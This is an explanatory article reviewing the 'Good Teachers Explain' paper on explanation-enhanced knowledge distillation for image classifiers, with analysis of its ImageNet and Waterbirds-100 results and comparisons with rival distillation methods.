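# Explanation-Enhanced Knowledge Distillation: The "Good Teachers Explain" Paper from Bernt Schiele's Group

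## What is explanation-enhanced distillation, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Explanation-enhanced knowledge distillation (e²KD) is a method for training a small image classifier to copy a larger one. The small model learns to match both the larger model's outputs and its explanations, which are maps showing how much each part of an image contributed to a class's score. Amin Parchami-Araghi, Moritz Böhle, Sukrut Rao and Bernt Schiele, all at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, presented the method in *Good Teachers Explain* at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision. They wanted the small model to give the same answers as the large one for the same reasons.

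### Knowledge distillation

Large networks classify well but take a lot of computation to run. Knowledge distillation is one way to reduce this. Engineers first train a large model, the teacher, and then train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the technique its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

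A classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p, and a temperature τ controls how sharp those probabilities are:

p_j = exp(z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

Suppose a teacher model gives a photograph of a BMW logits of 6 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 5, they are 57%, 26% and 17%. The order is the same, but the higher temperature makes it easier to see that the teacher scores "garbage truck" above "carrot". The label "car" alone doesn't include this information. Hinton and colleagues argued that the ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers reveal much about how a model generalises, and that a student can learn from them.

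Plain distillation trains the student to minimise the gap between the two sets of probabilities, both computed at the same temperature:

L_KD = τ² · D_KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two are identical. Raising the temperature τ shrinks the training signal roughly in proportion to 1/τ², and the factor τ² corrects for this so that the term keeps its weight relative to any other term in the loss.

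Distillation can make a small network much more accurate. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one that made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's softened probabilities, its errors fell to 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single offset in the output layer, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

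### Equal accuracy, different functions

Accuracy is the usual measure of success in distillation, and it leaves open whether the student has copied the teacher. In their conference slides Parchami-Araghi and colleagues illustrated this with two models that are each right on 66% of images and give the same answer on only 33%. Three images are enough to reproduce the case:

| Image | Teacher | Student | Same class? |
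|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | no |
| 2 | right | right | yes |
| 3 | wrong | right | no |

The last column gives the agreement, the share of test images to which both models assign the same class, right or wrong. The lowest possible value here is one in three, because two models that are each right on two images out of three must both be right on at least one. In general, accuracies of a and b guarantee only that the models agree on a share of at least a + b − 1 of the images.

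In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured how far students fall short of copying their teachers. They trained students on the teacher's outputs alone, without true labels, and in many runs gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so that a perfect copy was possible. With a small network on MNIST and plenty of extra images, agreement between student and teacher exceeded 99%. With a ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, agreement stayed below 80% even after they added tens of thousands of synthetic images. When they averaged five teachers and varied how they altered the training images, they reached 86% at best. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, a student of a single teacher agreed with it on 85.5% of test images, and a student of five averaged teachers agreed with them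 on 88.4%. The single teacher's student was slightly more accurate than its teacher (75.3% against 74.8%), which was possible only because it did not copy the teacher perfectly.

Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause. Larger students and more data helped little. The students did not even match their teachers on the images used for training. In a simplified test with a ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 78.95% after 300 epochs (passes through the data) and 83.3% after 5,000. They also tried starting the student from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 37.5% of the teacher in the blend, agreement rose to nearly 100%, but with 25% or less, training settled on a different and worse solution. So a good copy existed, but the optimiser did not find it unless training started close enough to it. If this diagnosis is right, more images alone will not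 close the gap, though a different training signal might.

Stanton and colleagues also warn about using agreement to measure how well a student copies its teacher. Agreement rises with accuracy arithmetically, even if neither model was distilled from the other. A model with 55% accuracy can agree with a 95% accurate model on at most 60% of images, while a model with 75% accuracy must agree with it on at least 70%. As a control, they therefore distilled more students from an unrelated teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own student did. A gain in agreement is evidence of better copying only to the extent that higher accuracy does not explain it.

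In the same month, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) gave a more optimistic account in *Knowledge distillation*. They also treated distillation as matching two functions, and proposed that it works if teacher and student receive the same crop of each image, the images include blends of two photographs (mixup), and training runs much longer than usual. They compressed a very large network with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet into a ResNet-50, which reached 80.30% after 300 epochs, 81.54% after 1,200 and 82.31% after 9,600. When they computed the teacher's outputs only once per image, the student began to overfit after about 600 epochs.

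Later authors sometimes contrast this result with that of Stanton and colleagues, but it is not a reply to them and measures something different. Beyer and colleagues reported only accuracy, not agreement between teacher and student. Accuracies of 83.0% and 82.31% guarantee agreement on only 65.3% of images. Actual agreement is surely higher, but the paper does not report it. The benefit of patience may also be specific to the setting. For language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that with a large amount of training text, distillation from the best-chosen teacher only matches ordinary training on the same amount, and distillation from other teachers does worse.

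The gap between score and behaviour remains a concern. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that a model that keeps its benchmark score through distillation does not necessarily keep its capabilities, and cites tests of distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy did not reveal.

### Two kinds of explanation

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues take their explanations from existing methods, one for ordinary networks and one for networks of a special design.

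Grad-CAM produces the explanations for the ordinary networks. The method, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), starts from the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. For a chosen class, it measures how much that class's logit would change with each cell of a grid, and averages over the cells to get one weight per grid. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, and sets negative totals to zero, on the reasoning that such cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. The result is a heat map for the chosen class, with 7 by 7 cells in the ResNets that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used. The map is approximate because the method treats the rest of the network as if it were linear.

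B-cos networks remove the approximation by changing the network itself. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) replaced the standard neuron with one whose weights have a fixed length of 1 and whose output depends on the cosine of the angle between weights and input, raised to a power B. If B is 2, an input at a cosine of 0.5 produces only a quarter of the maximum output, so a neuron responds strongly only to patterns that closely resemble its weights. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, and these matrices combine into a single matrix, W(x). The network's output is exactly W(x) multiplied by the image x. The row of W(x) for a class is the explanation for that class, and it tends to look like the relevant object because training pushes the weights to align with the input. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*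 (2023) extended the design to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

In this literature, "faithful" can describe either an explanation or distillation. An explanation is faithful if it correctly shows what a model used, and B-cos explanations are arguably more faithful in this sense than Grad-CAM maps. Faithful distillation produces a student that shares the teacher's behaviour beyond its accuracy. A student could closely reproduce its teacher's maps even if those maps poorly described what the teacher computes.

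### The added loss term

The method adds one term to plain distillation:

L = L_KD + λ · (1 − cos(E_T, E_S))

E_T and E_S are the teacher's and the student's explanations, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The cosine similarity multiplies the two maps cell by cell, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the maps' lengths. It equals 1 when the maps have the same pattern and 0 when they have no active cell in common.

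In each training step, both models receive the same crop of an image. Each model's explanation map is for the teacher's highest-scoring class, even if the student scores another class higher. The student's map is differentiable with respect to the student's weights, so gradient descent can adjust them to make the two maps more similar, while the teacher's weights stay fixed. In a variant that needs less compute, the teacher produces each image's explanation only once, and this "frozen" explanation is then cropped and flipped in the same way as the image.

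Suppose the teacher's and student's maps each have four cells, with values (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) for the teacher and (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) for the student. Both models use the first cell, but the teacher also uses the second and the student also uses the third. Both maps have length 1, so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the loss is 0.52. If every value in the student's map doubles, to (1.2, 0, 1.6, 0), the sum of products doubles to 0.96 and the map's length doubles to 2, so the similarity is still 0.48.

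The term therefore compares where the evidence lies and ignores its overall strength. The logits largely capture that strength, and L_KD already matches them. *Class Attention Transfer Based Knowledge Distillation* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2023) shows that in common convolutional networks, the average value of a class activation map is the logit of its class. These maps are essentially Grad-CAM maps with the negative values left in. With Grad-CAM, the added term lies between 0 and 1. With B-cos, whose weights can be negative, it can reach 2 if the student's map is the exact opposite of its teacher's.

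The term needs no true labels and adds no parameters to the student. If the teacher misclassifies an image, the student learns the teacher's evidence for the wrong class, which fits the aim of copying the teacher as it is. The user must still choose λ. In most experiments, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried values of 1, 5 and 10 with temperatures of 1 and 5, and kept the combination that did best on held-out images.

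### The case for copying explanations

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give several reasons for wanting a student model to match more than its teacher's accuracy. When a company replaces a model with a distilled version, users may find that it fails on cases the old one handled, even though overall accuracy is unchanged. The student may also rely on different features from the teacher. For example, the teacher may recognise a bird by its body while the student recognises it by the water behind it, and the difference stays hidden until a bird appears somewhere unusual.

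"Good Teachers Explain" also treats explanations as part of what a model provides. If people rely on a teacher's explanations, a student with worse ones is a worse replacement, whatever its accuracy. The paper cites the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act and predicts that interpretability will become "an intrinsic part of the model functionality", but it does not tie this forecast about regulation to any specific legal duty.

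From these reasons they derive three tests of faithful distillation, which they call desiderata:

- **High agreement with the teacher.** The student should assign the same classes as the teacher, including when it has little to learn from. The teacher may have trained on data that is proprietary or too large to reuse, so the test includes distillation with only 50 images per class, about 4% of ImageNet, and with images from an unrelated dataset.
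- **Learning the right features.** The teacher is a guided teacher, which earlier training with human annotations has taught to look at the object. The student then learns from images in which the background gives the class away, and the test images reverse that link.
- **Maintaining interpretability.** The student's explanations should keep properties of the teacher's, whether these come from the teacher's training, such as a tight focus on the object, or from its architecture.

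Agreement on new images and accuracy on unusual backgrounds are not part of the loss, so success on those tests would be informative. Similar explanations would provide less independent evidence, because the loss directly optimises for them.

### What was new

Alharbi, Vu and Thai had already distilled explanations before e²KD appeared in 2024. Their 2021 paper, *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, observed that students with good accuracy give explanations unlike their teachers'. They trained a separate network, an autoencoder, to predict the teacher's explanation from the image, and gave its output to the student as additional input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the student reached 90.9% accuracy, against 90.2% for plain distillation, and its Grad-CAM maps overlapped more with the teacher's (62% against 56.1%). However, the autoencoder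 made the student about 27% larger, so the accuracy gain may be partly due to size. In e²KD, the student has to produce the matching explanation by itself.

CAT-KD, by Guo and colleagues, is closer still. It matches class activation maps directly, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues accept that it counts as a form of explanation-enhanced distillation. The two methods' map losses are equivalent up to a constant, because the squared distance between two maps of length 1 is twice one minus their cosine similarity. However, CAT-KD compares maps for every class, shrinks them to 2 by 2 cells and trains on true labels. It aims to raise accuracy and make the transferred knowledge easier to understand. The method of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues keeps the full maps, uses only the teacher's top class and trains on the teacher's probabilities. Its originality therefore lies more in its purpose and the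 accompanying tests than in its formula.

The method also builds on model guidance, in which people draw boxes or outlines around objects and train a model to keep its explanations inside them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues replaced these human annotations with the teacher's explanation map. Nobody then has to annotate the student's training images, and the map provides graded values, whereas a box only separates inside from outside. However, the student can inherit a focus on the object only if the teacher has one, and the guided teachers in their experiments had learned theirs from human annotations.

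## Does matching explanations bring the student's answers closer to the teacher's?

In their main experiments, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues distilled a 34-layer network (ResNet-34) into an 18-layer one (ResNet-18). They did this once with ordinary networks and Grad-CAM maps, and once with B-cos networks and B-cos explanations. They also tried a B-cos DenseNet-169 as the teacher, which is deeper and has a different architecture from its ResNet-18 student. They trained the students on 50 images per class, 200 per class or the full ImageNet training set (about 1.28 million images), and tested every student on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's official validation set.

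The table gives accuracy first and agreement with the teacher second, in percent.

| Teacher | Images per class | Plain distillation | e²KD | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 50 | 49.8 / 55.5 | 54.9 / 61.7 | +5.1 / +6.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 200 | 63.1 / 71.9 | 64.1 / 73.2 | +1.0 / +1.3 |
| ResNet-34 | all | 71.8 / 81.2 | 71.8 / 81.6 | +0.0 / +0.4 |
| B-cos ResNet-34 | 50 | 35.3 / 38.4 | 43.9 / 48.4 | +8.6 / +10.0 |
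| B-cos ResNet-34 | 200 | 56.5 / 62.9 | 58.8 / 66.0 | +2.3 / +3.1 |
| B-cos ResNet-34 | all | 70.3 / 79.9 | 70.6 / 80.3 | +0.3 / +0.4 |
| B-cos DenseNet-169 | 50 | 37.3 / 40.2 | 45.4 / 49.0 | +8.1 / +8.8 |
| B-cos DenseNet-169 | 200 | 51.3 / 55.6 | 55.7 / 60.7 | +4.4 / +5.1 |
| B-cos DenseNet-169 | all | 71.2 / 78.8 | 71.9 / 79.8 | +0.7 / +1.0 |

The gains in agreement are large with 50 images per class and small with all the data. In the full-data run with ordinary networks, a gain of 0.4 points means the student agrees with its teacher on about 200 more of the 50,000 test images. They still disagree on about 9,200.

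The DenseNet results at 200 images per class are unusual because plain distillation gave lower accuracy (51.3%) than training the student on the true labels without a teacher (53.9%). Adding the explanation term raised the distilled student's accuracy above that of the label-trained student.

Agreement tends to rise with accuracy, as Stanton and colleagues warned, and e²KD's gains in agreement are about as large as its gains in accuracy would predict. When plain distillation of ordinary networks uses 200 images per class instead of 50, accuracy rises by 13.3 points and agreement by 16.4, or 1.23 points of agreement for each point of accuracy. At that rate, e²KD's accuracy gain of 5.1 points at 50 images should bring 6.3 points of agreement, and the measured gain is 6.2. The same calculation predicts 9.9 points for the B-cos ResNet-34, which gained 10.0, and 8.9 for the DenseNet, which gained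 8.8.

The explanation term therefore has much the same effect as extra images. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of the data, plain distillation of ordinary networks would need about 85 images per class to match e²KD with 50. This gain reflects better copying of the teacher, since neither student learns from true labels. But at 50 images per class, the e²KD student is no closer to its teacher than we would expect from its accuracy.

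### Why maps help most when images are few

Suppose all 50 training photographs of a fishing boat include water. A student can reproduce the teacher's score for "boat" by recognising either the hull or the water, and only the teacher's explanation map shows that the evidence lies on the hull. With 1,300 photographs, some of the boats will be on trailers or in dry dock, and a student that relies on water will get those scores wrong. Training on the logits alone will then correct the student, so the map adds little.

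Parchami-Araghi and colleagues argue that a full set of logits gives the student more information than a label does, and that an explanation adds still more. Curve fitting is a rough analogy. A cubic has four unknown coefficients, so it takes four points to determine it, or only two if the slope at each is also known. Explanations resemble slopes in that they describe how the output depends on the input, and Grad-CAM computes its weights from derivatives of the logit.

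The results fit this account, but the ImageNet experiments did not test it directly. One direct test would be to give the student uninformative maps and see whether the maps' content matters or whether any additional constraint would help.

### Are the gains consistent and large?

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues write in the published abstract that e²KD "consistently provides large gains over logit-based KD" in accuracy and agreement. Logit-based methods, such as plain distillation, train the student to match the teacher's outputs. The first preprint had the same sentence without "over logit-based KD".

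"Consistently" is fair for agreement, which rose in every comparison with plain distillation on ImageNet. "Large" fits the gains with 50 images per class and, for B-cos networks, arguably with 200, but not with the full data, where the ResNet-18 students in the table above gained 0.0, 0.3 and 0.7 points of accuracy.

The training recipe mattered more than the explanation term there. Under an older 100-epoch recipe, plain distillation reached 70.6% accuracy and 80.2% agreement, and e²KD reached 70.7% and 80.5%. The newer 200-epoch recipe raised plain distillation to 71.8% and 81.2%, a bigger improvement than the explanation term brought under either recipe.

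None of the tables shows how much the results vary across repeated runs. The small-data experiments all used the same random selection of images, which makes the methods easier to compare but doesn't show how much the results would change with a different selection. The limited size of the test set alone gives each figure a standard error of about 0.2 points, and variation between training runs would add to it. e²KD also had more chances to find a good setting, because for ordinary networks the researchers tried six combinations of temperature and λ for it and two temperatures for plain distillation. These factors could account for much of a gain of 0.4 points, but they could not plausibly produce gains of 5 to 10 points with three different teachers.

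The small-data experiments are also somewhat easier for every method than a real shortage of data would be. The researchers tuned the settings on 50 held-out images per class, as many as the students trained on in the smallest experiment. Someone with only 50 images per class would have to tune with fewer or give up some of the training images.

### Rival methods

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared e²KD with four other methods, all of which they trained with true labels:

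- **Attention transfer** trains the student to match maps of where the teacher's layers are most active, whatever the class.
- **ReviewKD** matches the teacher's intermediate features, using extra layers during training to convert the student's features into a comparable form.
- **CAT-KD**, the method of Guo and colleagues, matches class activation maps for all classes.
- **CRD**, or contrastive representation distillation, teaches the student how the teacher's internal representations of different images relate to one another.

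The table shows accuracy in percent for the ResNet-34 teachers.

| Method | Ordinary, 50 images | Ordinary, all data | B-cos, 50 images | B-cos, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, no teacher | 23.3 | 69.8 | 32.6 | 68.7 |
| Attention transfer | 38.3 | 69.7 | 41.9 | 69.0 |
| ReviewKD | 51.2 | 71.4 | 47.5 | 57.0 |
| CAT-KD | 32.2 | 70.9 | 53.1 | 63.9 |
| Plain distillation | 49.8 | 71.8 | 35.3 | 70.3 |
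| e²KD | 54.9 | 71.8 | 43.9 | 70.6 |

With ordinary networks and 50 images per class, e²KD was the most accurate. With B-cos networks, CAT-KD beat e²KD by 9.2 points in accuracy and 11.4 points in agreement (59.8% against 48.4%), and ReviewKD beat it too. At 200 images per class, CAT-KD and e²KD were about level. With all the data, CAT-KD and ReviewKD fell below a student trained on labels alone. Both methods were designed for ordinary networks, and the adaptation to B-cos may not have suited them.

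CAT-KD's win is awkward for e²KD as a specific method, but it supports the broader idea, since CAT-KD also works by matching maps.

The explanation term also improved CRD. With 50 images per class, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 34.7%. With all the data, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 70.5% and agreement with the teacher rose by 1.9 points, the largest full-data gain in agreement on ImageNet with these students. However, CRD with the explanation term was still less accurate than plain distillation.

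The appendix includes an ablation, a series of runs that turns CAT-KD into e²KD one change at a time. The runs use ordinary networks, and the accuracies below are for 50 images per class.

1. CAT-KD in its original form reached 32.2%.
2. Using full maps of 7 by 7 cells instead of 2 by 2 lowered accuracy to 24.4%. CAT-KD's loss averages over cells, so going from 4 cells to 49 made the map term about 12 times weaker. The student was then hardly better than one trained on labels alone (23.3%).
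3. Raising the weight of the map term to compensate brought accuracy to 35.0%, so the finer maps themselves were worth 2.8 points.
4. Replacing the true labels with the teacher's probabilities, and the maps for all classes with the map for the teacher's top class, raised accuracy to 53.1%.
5. Replacing class activation maps with Grad-CAM left it almost unchanged, at 52.9%.

The fourth step is by far the largest, at 18.1 points, and it combines two changes. Plain distillation, which uses the teacher's probabilities and no maps, already reaches 49.8%, so most of the step probably comes from changing the output loss. e²KD's lead over CAT-KD on ordinary networks therefore comes mainly from using the teacher's probabilities, and only a little from matching maps better.

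Maps also seem to help more when the student doesn't have the teacher's probabilities, so the two signals evidently overlap. Adding maps to true labels raised accuracy by 11.7 points, from 23.3% to 35.0%, while adding them to plain distillation raised it by 3.1 points in the ablation and 5.1 in the main experiment.

The last step of the ablation is e²KD, but it scores 2 points lower than e²KD in the main experiment, probably because the ablation fixed the weight of the map term at 10, whereas the main experiment used the best setting found on held-out images. If so, about 2 of the 5.1 points depend on good tuning.

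The paper has no equivalent ablation for B-cos networks, so the reason for CAT-KD's lead there is unclear. CAT-KD compares maps for all 1,000 classes, which may give the student more information about each image.

### Unrelated images and frozen explanations

To test distillation without the teacher's training data, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues distilled the ImageNet DenseNet-169 using only photographs from SUN397, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. Many ImageNet classes rarely appear in these photographs, but the teacher still produces logits and an explanation map for whichever class it ranks highest. The explanation term raised the student's ImageNet accuracy by a third, from 14.9% to 19.8%, and its agreement with the teacher from 16.7% to 22.1%. Its accuracy was still far below the 68.7% reached by a student trained on ImageNet labels.

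The reverse direction worked much better. When the teacher was trained on SUN397 and distillation used only ImageNet pictures, accuracy on SUN397 rose from 53.5% to 54.9% and agreement rose from 65.0% to 67.7%. A student trained on SUN397's own labels reached 57.7% accuracy and 67.9% agreement. ImageNet is much larger and more varied, which probably explains why it works better as a substitute.

With frozen explanations, the teacher processes each image once instead of 200 times over 200 epochs, and training reuses its stored logits and explanation map. These only approximate what the teacher would produce for an augmented image. If a random crop cuts off a dog's head, a teacher run on the cropped image might rely more on the paws and give a less confident prediction. Training with frozen explanations instead crops the stored map and uses the logits from the full image.

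The table shows the accuracy of the DenseNet-169's students in percent.

| Images per class | True labels, no teacher | Plain, frozen | e²KD, frozen | Plain, live | e²KD, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32.6 | 33.4 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 45.4 |
| 200 | 53.9 | 50.4 | 53.6 | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| all | 68.7 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 71.9 |

Frozen e²KD beats frozen plain distillation at every dataset size. It also beats plain distillation with a live teacher at 50 and 200 images per class, although at 200 a student trained on labels alone does just as well. With all the data, it trails plain distillation with a live teacher by 1.7 points in accuracy and 2.4 in agreement (76.4% against 78.8%). This limits its practical value, because running the teacher takes the most compute when the dataset is large.

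### Later uses of the idea

*XD-RCDepth* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a nearly identical loss to a different task, estimating the distance to every point in a road scene using camera and radar data. The loss compared the teacher's and the student's Grad-CAM maps at three layers. Since the task has no classes, the maps explain the average predicted depth. The student also trained on measured depths and, in some runs, with a second distillation loss that matched its predicted depths to the teacher's after sorting them into bins.

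| Distillation losses | Mean error within 80 m (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.232 |
| Maps only | 2.114 |
| Depth bins only | 2.132 |
| Both | 2.054 |

The map loss cut the error by 5.3% on its own and by a further 3.7% when added to the other loss, so maps can help outside classification and with a full training set. But when Sun and colleagues replaced an older student model's distillation method with both losses, the error at this range hardly changed (2.005 against 2.009). They measured error only against the true depths, so their results don't show whether the losses brought the student's predictions closer to the teacher's.

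In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) measured how well a student reproduces its teacher's output. They used eight explanation methods to map how much each source word contributed to each word of the teacher's translation, and fed these maps into the student's attention layers. They scored the student's output against the teacher's with BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences from 0 to 100. For French to English, the score rose from 53.4 without maps to 58.7 with the weakest method, GradientSHAP, and to 83.0 with the best, value zeroing, which measures how much a word's representation changes when the model ignores another word.

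These gains are much larger than e²KD's, but the translation student receives the maps at test time as well as in training, whereas an e²KD student has no access to its teacher after training. The maps come from the very translation that the student has to reproduce, so they carry information about the answer.

The study is more useful as evidence about which maps help. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues used random maps as a control, the students' BLEU scores against human translations fell by 2 to 3 points, so the content of the map matters, at least in that setting. The methods also ranked fairly consistently across three language pairs. Attention weights and value zeroing were at the top, followed by a method that multiplies a layer's activations by their gradients, the most similar to Grad-CAM of those compared. The most helpful maps tended to be those that a separate small network could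 most easily learn to reproduce. If the same is true of images, a map may help a student partly because it is easy to imitate, whether or not it describes the teacher's computation well.

There appears to be no published independent replication of e²KD, although its code is public. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) cite it as related work in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* but did not test it. Their own method, SubDistill, uses explanation techniques to find the parts of the teacher's internal representation that matter for a few chosen classes, and transfers only those. They distilled a large network into a small mobile one to tell wading birds apart. With 80% of the training images, accuracy rose from 89.1% with output matching alone to 96.8% with SubDistill. With 25% of the images, it rose from 77.1% to 91.2%. As with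 e²KD, the gain was larger when there was less data. Chormai and colleagues averaged each result over three training runs and reported standard errors, which reached 2.3 points on their much smaller test sets.

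## Does the student learn to rely on the right part of the image?

The ImageNet results measure how often the student agrees with its teacher, but not whether it uses the same features to reach its answers. ImageNet's test photographs resemble its training photographs, so a student that recognises boats by the water will usually be right on both. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on images with misleading backgrounds.

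### The Waterbirds-100 test

Waterbirds-100 is an artificial dataset that combines birds with land and water backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a model can classify all of them from the background alone. Half of the test images keep this pairing, and the other half show landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

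A model that used only the background would be right on all the matching images and wrong on all the reversed ones. A model that used only the bird would do about equally well on both, and one that guessed would score 50%. A score below 50% on the reversed images therefore suggests that the background outweighs the bird in most of them.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues want the student to be "right for the right reasons", a phrase they take from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017). In *Right for the Right Reasons*, a model meets this standard if the rules it has learned generalise well and fit what experts know about the problem. To illustrate the failure, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on ordinary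 test digits scored only 55% on these test images. Ross and colleagues then added a loss term that penalised the network if its output was sensitive to pixels an annotator had marked as irrelevant. With this term, the network no longer relied on the squares.

e²KD also has one term for answers and one for reasons, but it takes both from the teacher instead of from labels and annotators.

### How the teacher learned to use the bird

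The teacher was a ResNet-50 from *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same four researchers. Using Waterbirds-100, they had fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet to classify the images correctly and to keep its explanations inside boxes that people had drawn around the birds. Only 1% of the training images had boxes.

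One of the losses they tested, the Energy loss, rewards the model for the share of its positive evidence that falls inside the box:

L = L_class − λ · (positive map values inside the box / all positive map values)

If the map's positive values add up to 10 and those inside the box add up to 6, the share is 0.6. The loss doesn't require the evidence to fill the box, so the model can rely on the bird without using the background around it in the box.

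With this loss, an ordinary ResNet-50's average accuracy over several runs rose from 39.6% to 56.1% for landbirds on water, and from 53.7% to 60.7% for waterbirds on land. The particular model that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used as the teacher scored 99.0% on matching images but only 61.2% on reversed ones. An unguided ResNet-50 scores about 43% on reversed images, as inferred from Rao and colleagues' figures.

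### Results on reversed backgrounds

The students learned only from images with matching backgrounds. The table gives their accuracy on images with reversed backgrounds, then their agreement with the teacher on those images, both in percent.

| Student and training | Plain distillation | e²KD | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 700 epochs | 31.1 / 61.8 | 36.8 / 69.1 | +5.7 / +7.3 |
| ResNet-18, with mixup | 29.4 / 62.6 | 42.4 / 74.6 | +13.0 / +12.0 |
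| ResNet-18, five times longer | 37.9 / 69.2 | 47.7 / 80.2 | +9.8 / +11.0 |
| ConvNeXt, 700 epochs | 20.5 / 55.5 | 32.2 / 64.4 | +11.7 / +8.9 |
| EfficientNet, 700 epochs | 27.5 / 59.0 | 37.8 / 68.7 | +10.3 / +9.7 |
| MobileNet, 700 epochs | 22.3 / 57.0 | 36.0 / 68.2 | +13.7 / +11.2 |
| ShuffleNet, 700 epochs | 23.1 / 57.1 | 37.0 / 68.6 | +13.9 / +11.5 |

The longest run apparently kept mixup, which blends two photographs, as Beyer and colleagues recommend. B-cos students also improved. Their teacher, also a B-cos model, scored 55.1% on the reversed images.

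The explanation term helped in every comparison, and by more than it did on the full ImageNet data. With mixup and 700 epochs, e²KD did better on both measures than plain distillation did after training five times as long. Testing only on matching backgrounds would have missed most of this improvement, because the ResNet-18 students scored 95.5% to 97.3% there with plain distillation and 97.4% to 98.8% with e²KD.

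The likely reason is that every training image in Waterbirds-100 shows the bird on its usual background, so even a long training run includes no counterexamples for a student that relies on the background. On ImageNet, a student that relies on water to recognize boats can learn from the occasional image of a boat on a trailer. The teacher's logits on Waterbirds-100 provide little evidence that the bird matters, such as a slightly less confident score when leaves hide part of it, so the explanation map can add more.

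Still, every student scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best e²KD student, at 47.7%, was only about 5 points above the unguided ResNet-50. That comparison is rough because the ResNet-50 is a larger network and had ImageNet training. A ResNet-18 trained on the labels alone would be a better baseline, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues don't report one for Waterbirds-100.

### How much of the teacher's skill the student recovers

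With only two classes, accuracy and agreement are enough to work out how often both models are right. If they disagree on an image, exactly one of them is right. The two accuracies therefore add up to twice the share on which both are right, plus the share on which they disagree:

both right = (agreement − 1 + teacher's accuracy + student's accuracy) / 2

For plain distillation in the longest run, this gives (0.692 − 1 + 0.612 + 0.379) / 2, or about 34% of the images, and for e²KD about 45%. The other shares follow by subtraction. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do not report these shares, which are calculated from their figures.

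| Share of reversed-background images | Plain distillation | e²KD |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 34% | 45% |
| Only the teacher right | 27% | 17% |
| Only the student right | 4% | 3% |
| Both wrong | 35% | 36% |

The plain student recovers 56% of the teacher's correct answers, and the e²KD student recovers 73%. This is the paper's clearest evidence that matching explanations teaches the student something about how the teacher decides, because getting these answers right mostly requires looking at the bird.

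The student trained with plain distillation also repeats 90% of the teacher's mistakes, and the one trained with e²KD repeats 92%. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly reports that distillation passes on a teacher's wrong behaviour disproportionately, and more so as the student depends more on the teacher. But on Waterbirds-100 there is a simpler explanation for the shared mistakes. The teacher tends to fail on images where the background determines its prediction, and a student that relies on the background will fail on those images even without the teacher's influence.

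### Rival methods and the choice of settings

Two of the rival methods, attention transfer and ReviewKD, did about as well as e²KD. Attention transfer was slightly more accurate on reversed backgrounds in the 700-epoch run (37.6% against 36.8%), and ReviewKD was slightly more accurate in the longest run (49.3% against 47.7%). With mixup, e²KD was ahead of ReviewKD by 0.6 points. e²KD had the highest agreement in the two runs with mixup, and ReviewKD had the highest in the other run. Matching the teacher's internal features, or even maps of where its layers are active, therefore seems to give the student much of the same information as matching explanations. e²KD is easier to apply because it doesn't require deciding which layers of the two networks correspond.

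CAT-KD, the other method that matches class-specific maps, did worst in all three runs, scoring 26.1% to 31.3%. Its maps are only 2 by 2, so a bird in the middle of the picture would touch all four cells, and the maps could hardly distinguish it from its surroundings. This may explain the low scores, but CAT-KD also differs from e²KD in other ways.

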